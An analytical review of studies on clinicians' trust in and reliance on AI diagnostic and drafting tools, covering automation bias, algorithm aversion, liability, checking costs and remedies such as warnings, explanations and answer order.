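An invented example shows why the clinicians' answers may be reasonable anyway. Suppose 200 of 1,000 X-rays show a fracture. The software puts a box on 190 of them, and also on 120 of the 800 X-rays without a fracture. A box is then right only 61% of the time, but it raises the chance of a fracture from 20% to 61%. If there is no box, the chance falls to about 1%, although a clinician who was already fairly sure that the bone was intact learns little from this.

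The survey therefore gives some reason to doubt that clinicians forget what a tool might have missed. But the clinicians in the survey had the X-ray in front of them. A doctor reading a discharge summary may not have the record open, so she may never notice an omission. Unnoticed omissions can help explain why trust stays high among clinicians who miss errors. When a clinician has found an error, unnoticed omissions can explain her continued trust only by making that error look like the only one.

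### Fluent writing

Many people suspect that fluent text makes readers too trusting, since we are used to taking confident, articulate colleagues seriously. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* calls this plausible but found no study that tested it directly.

Automated suggestions can mislead experts even when they contain no prose. The same review describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. Each suggestion was only a category on a standard scale of suspicion for cancer. The first 10 suggestions were correct, to establish the system's credibility, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

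| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Good early performance and a plausible category were apparently enough for clinicians to trust a tool after seeing it fail. Fluent text might make the problem worse, but we can't tell from these results by how much. Researchers could find out by planting the same errors in well-written and clumsy versions of a letter, then comparing how many errors clinicians catch and how they rate their trust.

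### What respondents mean by "trust"

A clinician may tick "I trust this tool" when she means that it is useful as long as she checks it. Finding and correcting an error then doesn't conflict with her answer. Eight of the Danish respondents chose "other" for the trust question and explained that they trusted the software as support but not on its own. Some of the 38 who agreed may have meant the same thing.

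Other answers in that survey suggest that liking a tool and trusting it are at least partly separate. Of the 56 respondents, 48 were satisfied with the software as a decision-support tool, but at least 10 of those 48 did not agree that they trusted it to detect fractures correctly. In the Romanian survey, trust in accuracy and perceived usefulness were each associated with regular chatbot use after adjustment for the other. Respondents can evidently distinguish the two when asked about both, which a survey with a single question about trust doesn't let them do.

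Respondents may also want to please the person asking. A physician interviewed the Singapore doctors face to face at their workplace, and the doctors knew that another member of the research team had overseen the software's introduction. That team member attended two sessions, then stopped so as not to inhibit criticism. Kuang and colleagues acknowledge that participants may have moderated their answers. One doctor said that in their culture people do what their superiors say and nobody asks why. The doctors still criticised the software's false alarms and its inability to compare an X-ray with an earlier one, so politeness can't have shaped everything they said. The Danish survey was anonymous, which should have reduced the pressure to be positive.

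Randomly varying the wording of the question or who asks it would be an easy way to test for both misunderstanding and politeness, but neither the Danish nor the Singapore researchers did this.

### Following the advice for fear of a lawsuit

Doctors might also follow an AI they don't trust, since ignoring it would look bad in court. But this would not explain a high trust score.

In November 2026, Bettelheim (2026), in *Doctors who disagree with AI could face legal jeopardy*, reported on research that used mock jurors to study this risk. The main experiment dates from 2025. According to Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025), more than 1,300 members of the public read about a radiologist who had missed an abnormality and whom the patient's side was suing. In one case, the radiologist had missed a brain bleed:

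| What participants learned about the AI | Sided against the radiologist |
|---|---|
| Nothing, as the case did not mention AI | Just over 56% |
| It also missed the bleed | 50% |
| It also missed the bleed, and they learned how often its negative results are wrong | About 33% |
| It found the bleed | 72.9% |

In the other case, where the radiologist had missed a lung cancer, 78.7% sided against the radiologist if the AI had found it.

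In both cases, the abnormality was there, so an AI that disagreed with the radiologist was right. Participants never judged a doctor who had acted on a false alarm. But a radiologist looking at a scan doesn't know which alarms are false, and following up all of them may be legally safer. Michael Bernstein, who led the research, worries that doctors will order unnecessary scans for this reason.

*How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability* (Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues, 2026) reports a study of 1,202 US adults, 1,358 German adults and 248 German physicians, conducted in 2023 and 2024. Participants read about a cancer patient who was harmed after receiving either a standard or an unusual dose of chemotherapy. The doctor had either accepted or rejected an AI's recommendation. Participants rated from 1 to 7 whether other careful doctors could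 have made the same decision. The physicians' ratings matter because German courts rely heavily on medical experts.

| Dose the doctor gave | US public | German public | German physicians |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard, as the AI advised | 5.45 | 5.24 | 6.03 |
| Standard, against the AI's advice | 5.03 | 4.94 | 5.79 |
| Unusual, as the AI advised | 5.16 | 4.80 | About 6.1 |
| Unusual, against the AI's advice | 4.74 | 4.73 | 5.31 |

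Comparing doctors who gave the same dose is the fairest way to see the AI's effect. In all three groups, participants judged the doctor more reasonable when the AI had recommended that dose, although two of the six differences were small enough to be chance (the standard dose among German physicians and the unusual dose among the German public). Tacconelli and colleagues focus on comparing doctors who accepted and rejected the same advice. Participants considered it more reasonable to accept standard advice than to reject it, but considered accepting and rejecting unusual advice about equally reasonable. A doctor who suspects that an AI's unusual recommendation is wrong therefore has no clear legal reason to follow it.

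These experiments measured how other people judge doctors, but not whether doctors change their behaviour as a result. In *Physician Perspectives on the Potential Benefits and Risks of Applying Artificial Intelligence*, an interview study about psychiatry, physicians were wary of the legal risk when their assessment differed from the AI's. But other evidence makes it less likely that legal fear leads clinicians to follow AI. In Romania, 25% of regular chatbot users were afraid of liability, compared with 50% of the others. One of the less confident Singapore doctors worried about the legal consequences of acting on only the AI's result and her own reading. *Translating AI to the Bedside with Physician Buy-In*, a literature review, reports that most physicians would rely on their own judgement or a colleague's if the AI disagreed with them.

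Participants in the vignette experiment accepted half of the wrong recommendations even though no patient could sue them, so fear of a lawsuit is not necessary for people to accept wrong advice at that rate. The law could even encourage checking, since Bettelheim reports later work by the same team in which double-checking the AI's results could make jurors more favourable to the doctor.

### Which causes have the best evidence?

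The list below ranks possible causes by the strength of the evidence for them. Experiments in which researchers varied the cause count most, followed by findings that recur across different methods, and then explanations that are only plausible. A cause near the bottom could still matter a great deal.

| Rank | Cause | Best evidence | What it could explain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Time pressure | Experiment with 28 pathology experts | More reliance, with no evidence about trust |
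| 2 | Agreement with the clinician's own view | Interviews, a survey and a study of pathologists | Trust that recovers or survives after an error |
| 3 | Confidence in later checks | Singapore interviews, supported by correlations | Trust that survives an error |
| 4 | A loose meaning of "trust" | Comments and mismatched answers in the Danish survey | High trust scores that don't mean the clinician believes the output |
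| 5 | Wanting the tool to work | Correlation in the vignette experiment, but no clear sign of leniency towards wrong advice | Trust that survives an error |
| 6 | Fear of a lawsuit | Large experiments on how people judge doctors, none on what doctors do | Accepting advice without trusting it |
| 7 | Fluent writing | No direct test | Mostly errors that clinicians miss |

Time pressure has the strongest evidence, but it concerns what clinicians do with the output, not why the doctor in the opening example ticked "agree". The second and third causes fit her better. She has probably seen many letters that matched what she knew about the patient, and she caught the one wrong dose before it did any harm.

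The evidence for those two causes is still thin, partly because researchers rarely measure trust and behaviour together. *Factors Influencing the Effectiveness of AI-Assisted Decision-Making in Medicine*, an earlier version of the review on clinicians' attitudes, found only five studies that measured clinicians' performance, attitudes and decisions at once. The order of this table could easily change if an experiment varied either cause and recorded clinicians' trust before and after they found an error.

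## When is continued trust reasonable, and when do clinicians trust too little?

A clinician who keeps trusting an AI tool after finding an error may be right to, because one error is weak evidence against a tool with a long good record. Suppose she has checked 100 AI-drafted letters against the patients' records and found 95 correct. If the next letter contains an error, her estimate of the tool's accuracy should fall from 95% to 95/101, or about 94.1%.

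That drop is much smaller than her uncertainty before the error, since 95 correct letters out of 100 are compatible with a true accuracy between about 89% and 98%. She also already expected about one letter in 20 to be wrong, so if she became much more suspicious after seeing one, she would be counting the tool's known error rate against it twice.

The same error should matter more to a colleague who has checked only 10 letters and found 9 correct. His estimate of the tool's accuracy should fall from 90% to 9/11, or 82%. A run of errors should also worry the experienced clinician. If the tool were still right 95% of the time, she would find three or more errors in only about one in 90 sets of ten letters. A software update might explain the run, and then her first 100 letters would be evidence about an older version of the tool.

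### When a good record misleads

An average can hide a task that the tool does badly. Suppose 80 of the clinician's first 100 letters were for patients on a few drugs, and all 80 were correct. The other 20 were for patients on ten or more drugs, and 5 of those were wrong. If the new error is also in a letter for a patient on ten or more drugs, the tool has got 15 of 21 such letters right, or 71%. Her overall figure of 94.1% is still correct, but it is a poor guide to the tool's accuracy for the next such patient.

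Her record also includes only the errors she noticed. If she catches half of all errors, the five she found in 100 letters mean there were probably about ten, so the tool's accuracy was nearer 90%. She could estimate the total by dividing the errors she noticed by the share she catches, but she rarely knows that share. It may also fall as she comes to trust the tool. Suppose two batches of 100 letters each contain five errors. She catches four in the first batch, then checks less carefully and catches two in the second. By her count, accuracy rose from 96% to 98%, but it was 95% in both batches.

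One clinician's experience can hardly rule out rare but dangerous errors. When an error has not appeared in *n* cases, its true rate could still be as high as about 3/*n* (the 95% upper limit given by the statistical "rule of three"). A clinician who has carefully checked 300 letters without finding a life-threatening error can therefore be fairly sure only that the rate is below 1 in 100. To be equally sure that it is below 1 in 1,000, she would need to check 3,000 letters without finding one. A hospital can reach that number by pooling its clinicians' checks.

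### What checking costs

Even a clinician who knows the error rate has to decide how much to check. Suppose 1,000 letters contain 20 serious errors, 15 in the doses, allergies and follow-up instructions and 5 elsewhere. Reading a draft without opening the record catches a fifth of them, and checking a passage against the record catches four fifths of the errors in it. Checking only the doses, allergies and follow-up instructions adds 2 minutes per letter, and checking everything adds 6. All these numbers are invented.

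| Per 1,000 letters | Check nothing | Check selectively | Check everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extra time | None | 33 hours | 100 hours |
| Serious errors caught | 4 | 13 | 16 |
| Serious errors missed | 16 | 7 | 4 |

Selective checking catches nine more errors than reading alone and takes 3.7 hours for each extra error. Checking everything catches another three and takes 22 hours for each of those. Many people would think it worth 22 hours of a doctor's time to prevent a death, but not to prevent a repeated blood test.

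Selective checking is a good compromise only if the clinician knows where the errors are. If 5 of the 20 errors were in the passages she checks and 15 were elsewhere, she would catch only three more than by reading alone, at 11 hours each. Checking everything would then catch another nine at about 7 hours each, which is less time per error. Likewise, the Romanian users who checked only part of their AI text made a good compromise only if they knew where its errors were. Omissions make selective checking harder, because checking every dose in a letter will not reveal a drug that the letter leaves out.

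A tool that makes fewer errors justifies less checking. If it made a tenth as many serious errors, selective checking would take 37 hours for each extra one caught, and extending the checks to everything would take 222 hours for each further one. But someone first has to measure both the error rate and how much work checking takes. Strong and colleagues describe verifying output, settling disagreements with the AI and documenting the reasons as hidden work that measures of speed often leave out. Only 3 of the 11 documentation studies they reviewed measured efficiency objectively.

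### Giving up on an algorithm too soon

Clinicians can also lose more trust than an error warrants. When people choose a human's forecasts over a more accurate algorithm's, psychologists call it algorithm aversion. *Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015) reported five experiments with 2,367 laboratory volunteers and online workers rather than clinicians.

In the first experiment, 361 people played a business school's admissions officer and predicted how well past students had done. Some first watched a statistical model make 15 forecasts and saw the true result after each. Others made forecasts themselves, did both, or skipped this stage. Everyone then chose whether to base their bonus on the model's forecasts for ten more students or on their own.

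People who had watched the model were less likely to choose it, although it was more accurate than they were. Across the five experiments, people who saw both sets of forecasts were among the least likely to choose the model, even though 83% of them saw it do better. In the first experiment, confidence in the model averaged 3.04 out of 5 among people who had skipped the first stage and 2.49 among those who had watched only the model. People who had seen only their own mistakes were not clearly less confident in themselves.

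Some of this loss of confidence was reasonable. Participants had read that thoughtful analysts built the model, and then saw it miss students' true ranks by an average of 23 percentiles. They had no long record to weigh against those misses, so 15 forecasts should have changed their opinion. But they were wrong to prefer their own forecasts, which missed by about 27 percentiles. In another task, where people ranked US states by airline passengers, their errors were nearly twice as large as the model's, yet watching the model still made them less willing to use it.

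The choice was also all or nothing. In *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2018) found that people will use an imperfect algorithm if they can modify its output even slightly. A doctor can always edit an AI-drafted letter, so she may be more forgiving of a drafting tool than of software that only gives a prediction.

Trust also depends on whether people expect a tool to improve. In seven preregistered studies, Reich, Kaju and Maglio (2022) found that consumers avoided algorithms partly because they assumed that algorithms, unlike people, cannot learn from their mistakes. The Singapore doctors who accepted their X-ray software because they expected it to improve believed the opposite.

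*Algorithm appreciation* (Logg, Minson and Moore, 2019) reports six experiments in which lay people followed advice more closely when they thought it came from an algorithm than from a person. This is compatible with the earlier results, because participants in those studies who had not seen the model perform were also more confident in it than in themselves.

Aversion to AI seems small on average. Zehnle, Hildebrand and Valenzuela (2025) combined experiments on 76,142 consumers and found an average effect of −0.21 standard deviations. If one person rated an AI and another rated the alternative, the AI would get the lower rating about 56% of the time. They also argue that aversion depends heavily on context, is changing quickly and is often an artefact of how researchers study it.

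Another meta-analysis, covering more than 160 studies, found that people prefer AI when they consider it more capable than humans and the task does not need personalisation, according to MIT Sloan. In MIT's *How we really judge AI*, co-author Jackson Lu adds that people are averse to AI when either condition is not met. Doctors tailor treatment to each patient, so we might expect more aversion to AI in treatment decisions than in reading scans, but neither meta-analysis was specifically about clinicians.

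### Dermatologists who kept to their own judgement

In an experiment by Küper and colleagues, clinicians relied too little on good advice. Between June and September 2023, 223 dermatologists in Germany each rated 24 images of skin lesions on a scale from definitely benign to definitely malignant. After each rating, they saw a simulated AI's verdict and could change their answer. They knew that the AI was about 80% accurate, and it was wrong on 5 of the 24 images.

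In 1,384 cases, the dermatologist was wrong at first and the AI was right, but the dermatologist switched to the right answer in only 139 of them (10.0%). In the 569 cases where the dermatologist was right and the AI was wrong, the dermatologist kept the right answer in 487 (85.6%).

According to the published counts, the dermatologists were right in 63.9% of cases before the advice and 64.9% after it. They would have been right in 79% if they had always followed the advice.

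The dermatologists learned which verdicts were wrong only at the end, so they had not lost trust by watching the AI fail. They may have assumed they were more than 80% accurate themselves, and nothing in the task would have corrected them. Those with more years of experience trusted and relied on the AI less, but were not noticeably more accurate.

The scoring makes the 10.0% look somewhat worse than it is. Küper and colleagues counted a rating as right only if it was above 60 out of 100 for a malignant lesion or no higher than 40 for a benign one. A dermatologist who raised her rating of a melanoma from 30 to 55 after the AI's warning would have taken the advice seriously, but both ratings would have counted as wrong. Such moves can't explain much of the result, though, because dermatologists moved on average only about a tenth of the way towards the advice.

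Trust scores only weakly predicted who would use the advice. Küper and colleagues report that trust explained 24.1% of the variation in how often dermatologists switched to correct advice, but their test statistic (F = 13.9 with 222 degrees of freedom) corresponds to about 6%. The reported figure is probably the correlation (0.241), which has to be squared to give the share of variation.

Dermatologists with higher trust switched to right advice more often, but they also gave up more of their own right answers. Raising everybody's trust might still have helped with this AI, because cases where the dermatologist was wrong and the AI was right were more than twice as common as the reverse. For example, if dermatologists had switched to the AI's right answer in 20% of the former cases and kept their own right answer in 75% of the latter, they would have gained about 138 right answers and lost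 about 60. Whether patients would benefit depends on which answers changed, since missing a melanoma is worse than removing a harmless mole.

### Trust that consists of checking

Some clinicians trust a tool because they can check it. In *Augmenting Clinical Decision-Making with an Interactive and Interpretable AI Copilot*, Zhu, Sui and colleagues (2026) tested AICare, which predicts a dialysis patient's risk of dying within a year or a pregnant woman's risk of giving birth early. It plots the risk over time, lists the test results behind it and adds a summary written by DeepSeek language models from 2025. The 16 participants were 11 doctors, two nurses, two medical students and an intern. Each assessed five patients with AICare and five without.

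Their trust in AICare averaged 5.18 out of 7. One chief physician described using it as "a process of verification and comparison", testing whether her own reasoning fitted the data. Screen recordings of nine senior and three junior clinicians showed that the seniors inspected points on the risk curve more often (2.13 times on average, against 0.60 for the juniors) and moved more often between the patient's history and current results.

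The senior clinicians reported no less trust than the juniors (5.37 against 4.94). So people can check a tool a lot and still trust it, although the Romanian survey found that higher trust tended to go with less checking. But there were only three juniors, and the seniors may have inspected the curve more because it was hard to read, as several participants called the chart messy or overwhelming.

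It is also unclear whether the checking worked. Participants' confidence rose from 3.29 to 3.71 out of 5 with AICare. Accuracy rose from 62.5% to 72.5%, but Zhu and colleagues compared it for only eight participants, so the difference could easily be chance. The model's prediction was wrong for some of the patients, but the main results do not show whether the people who checked more caught more of those errors.

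Doctors sometimes checked the AI against the evidence, for example by clicking on a date to read the patient's albumin level. At other times they asked whether its top risk factors matched what they had learned in medical school. This was closer to judging whether the AI's reasoning sounded plausible, and a wrong prediction can come with plausible risk factors.

Implausible output could destroy trust at once. In one case, the written summary flagged a digestive disease even though the patient's value for it was zero. The chief physician who reported this said a doctor cannot trust a conclusion that contradicts clinical common sense.

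A large loss of trust can be reasonable after one error if the error reveals something about its cause. A doctor can learn little about the next letter from a misspelt drug name, but a summary that contradicts its own data suggests a fault that could affect any patient. Judging the tool only by the figure of 95 letters in 100 makes such a loss of trust look like an overreaction, because it counts all errors as equally informative.

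### Why the studies seem to conflict

In their review, Strong and colleagues found reports that some clinicians accepted wrong recommendations, while others dismissed alerts or avoided the AI. They cite an intensive care simulation and a radiography experiment in which trust collapsed after errors. These findings do not necessarily contradict one another, because the studies differ in ways that should affect trust.

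| | Who took part | Own answer first? | Did they learn of errors during the task? | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dietvorst and colleagues | Lab volunteers and online workers | Only in some groups | Yes, in groups that watched the model | Many rejected a better model |
| Vignette experiment | Mostly nurses | No | Yes, after every case | Accepted half of the wrong advice |
| Küper and colleagues | Dermatologists | Yes | No | Rarely took right advice |
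| Zhu and colleagues | Mostly doctors | No | Only if they spotted them | Fairly high trust, built partly on checking |

Part of the conflict comes from which cases researchers count. The nurses and physicians in the vignette experiment accepted 50% of wrong recommendations, and the dermatologists' final answer was wrong in 56% of the 1,115 cases with wrong advice. The dermatologists seem far harder to mislead if we count only the cases they first got right, because they kept 85.6% of those answers when given wrong advice.

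They had been wrong in 49% of those cases before seeing the advice, so the AI raised their error rate by only 7 percentage points. Nobody knows the equivalent figure for the nurses, because they never answered without the AI.

Answering before seeing the AI's recommendation may also make people less willing to change their minds. A dermatologist who has just rated a lesion as benign must admit a mistake to change that rating, while a nurse who sees the case and the recommendation together has no earlier answer to give up. This could explain some of the dermatologists' reluctance, but so could their expertise. Küper and colleagues note that lay people in a similar experiment, who matched paintings to art periods, relied on the AI more than the dermatologists did.

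Feedback alone doesn't explain why some people keep relying on a tool after learning of its errors and others don't. The participants in the vignette experiment learned of 11 errors and still accepted a lot of wrong advice, while the business school forecasters avoided a model after seeing its errors. The forecasters' task may have mattered more. Every forecast that was off by a few percentiles looked like an error, and their own forecasts were an obvious alternative. A clinician whose AI scribe makes one mistake in a long note sees mostly correct text, and her alternative is to write the note herself.

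High stakes are a less convincing reason for the dermatologists' caution, although Küper and colleagues suggest this explanation. Their participants were anonymous and unpaid, and no patient depended on the answers. Real stakes might also make a dermatologist more or less willing to follow the AI, depending on its advice. She might follow it when it calls a lesion malignant, since the result would be a biopsy, but not when it calls a lesion benign and she disagrees, since she could miss a cancer.

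## Do training, explanations or a different order help clinicians catch errors?

Hospitals can train clinicians to use AI, show a warning or an explanation beside its advice, ask clinicians for their own answer before they see the AI's, or link AI text to the patient's record. Of these, only the warning has clearly improved physicians' results in a randomised trial with planted errors, and that trial does not show how many errors they caught.

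A change in stated trust doesn't show that a remedy works. A course could lower doctors' average trust rating from 4 to 3 out of 5 while they still catch only 10 of 20 planted errors. Another course could leave trust at 4 but raise the number of errors caught from 10 to 15. Few studies count caught errors directly, so the next best evidence is how accurate clinicians are when the AI is wrong.

### Training

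Wrong advice can still badly mislead clinicians after training. In a trial in Pakistan between June and August 2025, the scores of physicians with 20 hours of AI training fell when they received flawed GPT-4o suggestions. NEJM AI published the trial in 2026. According to the preprint, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, the training covered what language models can do, how to write prompts and how to evaluate the output critically.

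The 44 physicians had 75 minutes to diagnose six vignettes. Half were offered GPT-4o's unmodified recommendations. For the other half, the researchers had put errors into the recommendations for three of the vignettes. Consulting the recommendations was optional, and NEJM Clinician reports that about 70% of each group did so.

| | Unmodified advice | Errors in 3 of 6 cases | Adjusted difference (95% confidence interval) |
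|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic reasoning score | 84.9% | 73.3% | −14.0 points (−19.7 to −8.3) |
| Right diagnosis ranked first | 90.5% | 76.1% | −18.3 points (−26.6 to −10.0) |

These figures are averages over all six cases, but only three contained errors. If both groups did equally well on the other three, the AI's bad advice lowered the reasoning score by about 28 points in the flawed cases, and physicians still ranked the right diagnosis first in more than half of them. So they did not always follow the AI, but they missed many errors that their course should have prepared them to catch.

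The trial can't show whether the course helped, because every participant had taken it. The course prevented 6 points of damage if untrained physicians would have lost 20 points to the same flawed advice, and none if they would have lost 14. A related trial, *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians*, has the same limitation because all 60 participants had AI training. A fair test would randomly assign physicians to take the course before or after the experiment, and give both groups the same flawed advice.

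Asking doctors to consider how much to trust a tool may achieve little if they have no way to find out how reliable it is. In a 2024 experiment, *Facilitating Trust Calibration in Artificial Intelligence–Driven Diagnostic Decision Support Systems*, physicians read a patient's history alongside an AI's list of possible diagnoses. Those who completed a "trust calibration" step were no more accurate than those who did not. They overestimated the AI's accuracy by about 30%, and the experiment included nothing to alert them to this.

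### A warning beside the advice

Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) tried giving physicians that missing information. In their preprint, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, 72 physicians with AI training judged six vignettes with optional advice from ChatGPT-5.1. The researchers planted serious errors in three of the recommendations.

One group of physicians saw only the advice. The other group also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark, along with an accuracy score and a coloured traffic light for each recommendation. The score was the average from three language models of different families. The second group scored 7.6 percentage points higher on diagnostic reasoning (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

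This is the most encouraging result for any of the remedies, although the true benefit could be small. It's also unclear whether physicians caught more errors. Red lights may have helped them reject wrong advice, but the benefit could also have come from green lights persuading them to accept right advice that they would otherwise have ignored. The trial tested the benchmark figure and the traffic light together, so a hospital can't tell whether it needs both.

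The traffic light partly replaces the physician's checking with checking by other AI models, which works if those models detect the error. The planted errors may have been fairly easy to detect because ChatGPT had not made those mistakes itself. Errors that arise naturally could be harder to detect if language models tend to share them. For example, if all four models rely on the same outdated treatment guideline, the light will be green even though the advice is wrong. A physician who sees a green light might then check less than she would have without the light.

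### Explanations

An explanation can in principle expose a bad recommendation. If software labels an X-ray as showing pneumonia but highlights the patient's shoulder, the doctor has a reason to doubt the diagnosis. The US Food and Drug Administration has called on developers to make their models' logic as transparent as possible, so that clinicians can review it.

Jabbour and colleagues tested this idea in an experiment published in JAMA in 2023, before most of the language-model studies. According to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, 457 hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants judged why patients had respiratory failure. They saw chest X-rays with an image-reading model's ratings for pneumonia, heart failure and chronic lung disease. Half of them also saw a heat map showing which parts of the image the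 model had used.

Without AI, the clinicians were correct about 73% of the time. A reasonably accurate model raised this by 2.9 percentage points without heat maps and by 4.4 with them. The researchers also trained models to be biased. One rated pneumonia as likely whenever the patient was 80 or older, and its heat maps highlighted signs of age, such as low bone density, instead of the lungs. Biased models lowered clinicians' accuracy by 11.3 points, and the heat maps did not restore it.

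Jabbour argues that clinicians have to understand both the explanation and what it is meant to convey. A doctor who sees colour over the collarbones might dismiss it as noise. To recognise the fault, she would have to work out that the model was estimating the patient's age from the bones and using age to predict pneumonia.

Explanations don't always add much when the AI is good, either. The review *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* describes an experiment in which 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans. Their accuracy was 82.5% alone, 87.7% with the AI's prediction and 88.5% when they also saw a map of the areas behind the prediction. The gain from adding the map was not statistically significant. The map could still have helped in the few cases where the AI was wrong without changing the average much, so this is weaker evidence about error detection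 than the experiment with biased models.

Written explanations are easier to follow than heat maps, but a wrong one can be persuasive. *Impact of AI misinformation on diagnostic accuracy and confidence calibration* (Teng, Tan and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial with 111 medical students. Misleading AI explanations made the students' diagnoses less accurate. Correct explanations did not significantly improve accuracy compared with no explanation, though a trial of this size could have missed a small benefit.

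Students who saw misleading explanations were also not reliably more confident in their right answers than in their wrong ones. If they looked up only the diagnoses they felt unsure about, they would leave many wrong ones unchecked.

These students were novices, and experienced doctors might have noticed that the explanations were wrong. An experiment on skin conditions seems to support this possibility. Columbia University describes it in *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, and MIT in Zewe's *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*. Both articles name the same lead author, Orson Xu, and the same journal, Nature Medicine, so they describe one study.

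In the preprint *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*, Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025) asked 153 primary care physicians to diagnose 12 photographs each. An image-reading model that was right in about 79% of cases suggested a diagnosis. Some physicians saw only its prediction and confidence, while others also saw a heat map, similar images or a written explanation from GPT-4V, an OpenAI model from 2023.

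Wrong predictions changed the physicians' accuracy by about 2 percentage points at most, whichever explanation they saw. In a separate task, 623 lay people judged whether a mole was a melanoma. Wrong predictions lowered their accuracy by 14.6 points without an explanation and by 21.1 points with a written one. Xu and colleagues conclude that expertise protected the physicians.

However, without AI, the physicians' first choice of diagnosis was right in only 11.5% of cases, because the task was hard and they had only a photograph. Even if every physician had copied every wrong AI prediction, accuracy in those cases could have fallen by only about 11.5 points, assuming those cases were about as hard as the rest.

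Accuracy also stays the same when a physician switches from one wrong answer to another. Suppose a patient has Lyme disease, the physician first says eczema, and the AI says ringworm. If the physician changes her answer to ringworm, she has followed bad advice, but her score is still zero. The share of final answers that matched the AI's wrong diagnosis would be a much better test of whether physicians resisted it.

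### Answering before the AI does

Doctors who have already committed to a diagnosis may be harder to mislead. Xu and colleagues tested this by randomly varying when physicians saw the AI's suggestion. Some answered alone, then saw the suggestion and could revise their answer. Others saw the suggestion first, then reconsidered their answer after the researchers hid the suggestion.

Whether the AI came first or second made no clear difference to physicians' final accuracy. The difference was 2 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from 9 points in one direction to 5 in the other. But when the AI came first, more people were "deferential", meaning they got every case wrong that the AI got wrong. Among physicians who saw GPT-4V's explanations, putting the AI first raised the deferential share by 19 percentage points.

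The 19-point rise could easily be chance. The experiment divided 153 physicians among four kinds of explanation and two orders, which leaves about 19 in each group, so the rise amounts to about four physicians.

The definition of "deferential" is also too broad for such a hard task. Each physician met two or three wrong predictions. A physician who ignored the AI and was right 11.5% of the time would have a 70 to 80% chance of getting all of those cases wrong and being counted as deferential. This affects both orders, so it doesn't explain the difference between them, but many of the physicians counted as deferential may not have deferred to the AI.

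In the preprint, Xu and colleagues write that seeing the AI's diagnosis first led to worse outcomes when it was wrong. Their claim in the abstract of the 2026 journal version is more cautious and fits the evidence better. They write there that showing the AI's diagnosis first "may lead to stronger anchoring bias", a tendency to stay too close to the first answer one sees.

Another trial even found some advantage in letting the AI go first. In *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues studied 70 US physicians between December 2024 and January 2025, using a version of GPT-4 they had instructed to compare its reasoning with the physicians' own. Average scores were 75% without AI, 82% when physicians answered before seeing the AI's opinion and 85% when the AI went first.

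The 3-point difference between the two orders could be due to chance (95% confidence interval −1.7 to 7.6). But physicians who saw the AI first scored 8.9 points higher on the final diagnosis and next steps (1.1 to 16).

This is compatible with the idea that going first helps doctors resist errors. GPT-4 alone scored higher than the physicians did without it, and its advice contained no planted errors. Following such an accurate tool more often usually raises the average score, even if the doctor also follows more of its mistakes.

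In an invented set of 100 cases, a doctor alone would be right in 75 and the AI in 90. Both are right in 70 cases, only the AI in 20, only the doctor in 5, and neither in 5.

| | AI answers first | Doctor answers first |
|---|---|---|
| Ends with the right answer when only the AI is right (20 cases) | 14 | 10 |
| Ends with the right answer when only the doctor is right (5 cases) | 2 | 4 |
| Right final answers, out of 100 | 86 | 84 |

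The doctor resists twice as many errors when she answers first, but she gets two fewer cases right overall. The better order for patients depends on how bad the mistakes are. If the AI's rare errors include missed heart attacks, answering first could be well worth a small loss in average accuracy. The dermatologists studied by Küper and colleagues may show the drawback of this order, since they answered first and then rejected most of the good advice.

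When clinicians answer first, their answers can also influence the AI's. In the trial by Everett and colleagues, physicians who went first pasted their answers into the system along with the case. The researchers had instructed the AI to analyse the case independently, but it did not always do so. In a sample of 58 cases, its supposedly independent list contained all three of the physician's initial diagnoses 48% of the time when the physician went first, compared with 3% when the AI did. A doctor who sees the AI repeat her own diagnosis may take it for confirmation. To prevent this, the software could hide her answer from the model until the model has produced its own.

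Physicians' opinions of the tool would not have revealed any of these differences. In both groups, 96 to 97% said that the AI's recommendations had made them more confident in their list of diagnoses. But among those who went first, scores for the final diagnosis and next steps fell in 12 cases after they saw the AI's opinion, or about 8%. (They rose in 52.)

None of this transfers easily to ambient scribes and drafting tools, because a doctor who writes her own discharge letter before reading the AI's draft has no reason to use the tool. She could instead note the main diagnosis, the drug changes and the follow-up plan before opening the draft. This could help her notice omissions in particular, because she could check the draft against her notes, but neither of these trials tested it.

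### References to the patient's record

For drafting tools, a more natural remedy is to show the source of each statement. A doctor who doubts a dose of 50 mg could then find the clinic note that gives 25 mg without searching the whole record.

In *Verifiable Summarization of Electronic Health Records Using Large Language Models*, Verma, Alsentzer and colleagues (2025) used a May 2024 version of GPT-4o to summarise the records of patients with heart failure, with references of this kind. Each summary ended with a list of the source notes, including their types and dates. The references were not clickable, so physicians had to scroll to the bottom and find the note themselves.

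In a pilot, eight physicians answered 19 questions about each of eight patients. They had the record alone for half of the patients and the record plus a summary for the rest.

| | Record alone | Record and summary | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average time per patient | 10.30 minutes | 9.45 minutes | 0.46 |
| Correct answers | 88.1% | 86.7% | 0.42 |

The pilot measured how quickly and accurately physicians reviewed a record. Verma and colleagues planted no errors in the summaries and did not score whether physicians found the errors already there, so the pilot did not measure error detection. No one received a summary without references, so the results can't show what the references contributed.

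The pilot gives limited evidence of how often physicians check summaries. For each answer, physicians had to say whether they had consulted the record, even if only to confirm the summary. When they had a summary, they answered 69.5% of the questions from it alone, even though references make checking possible.

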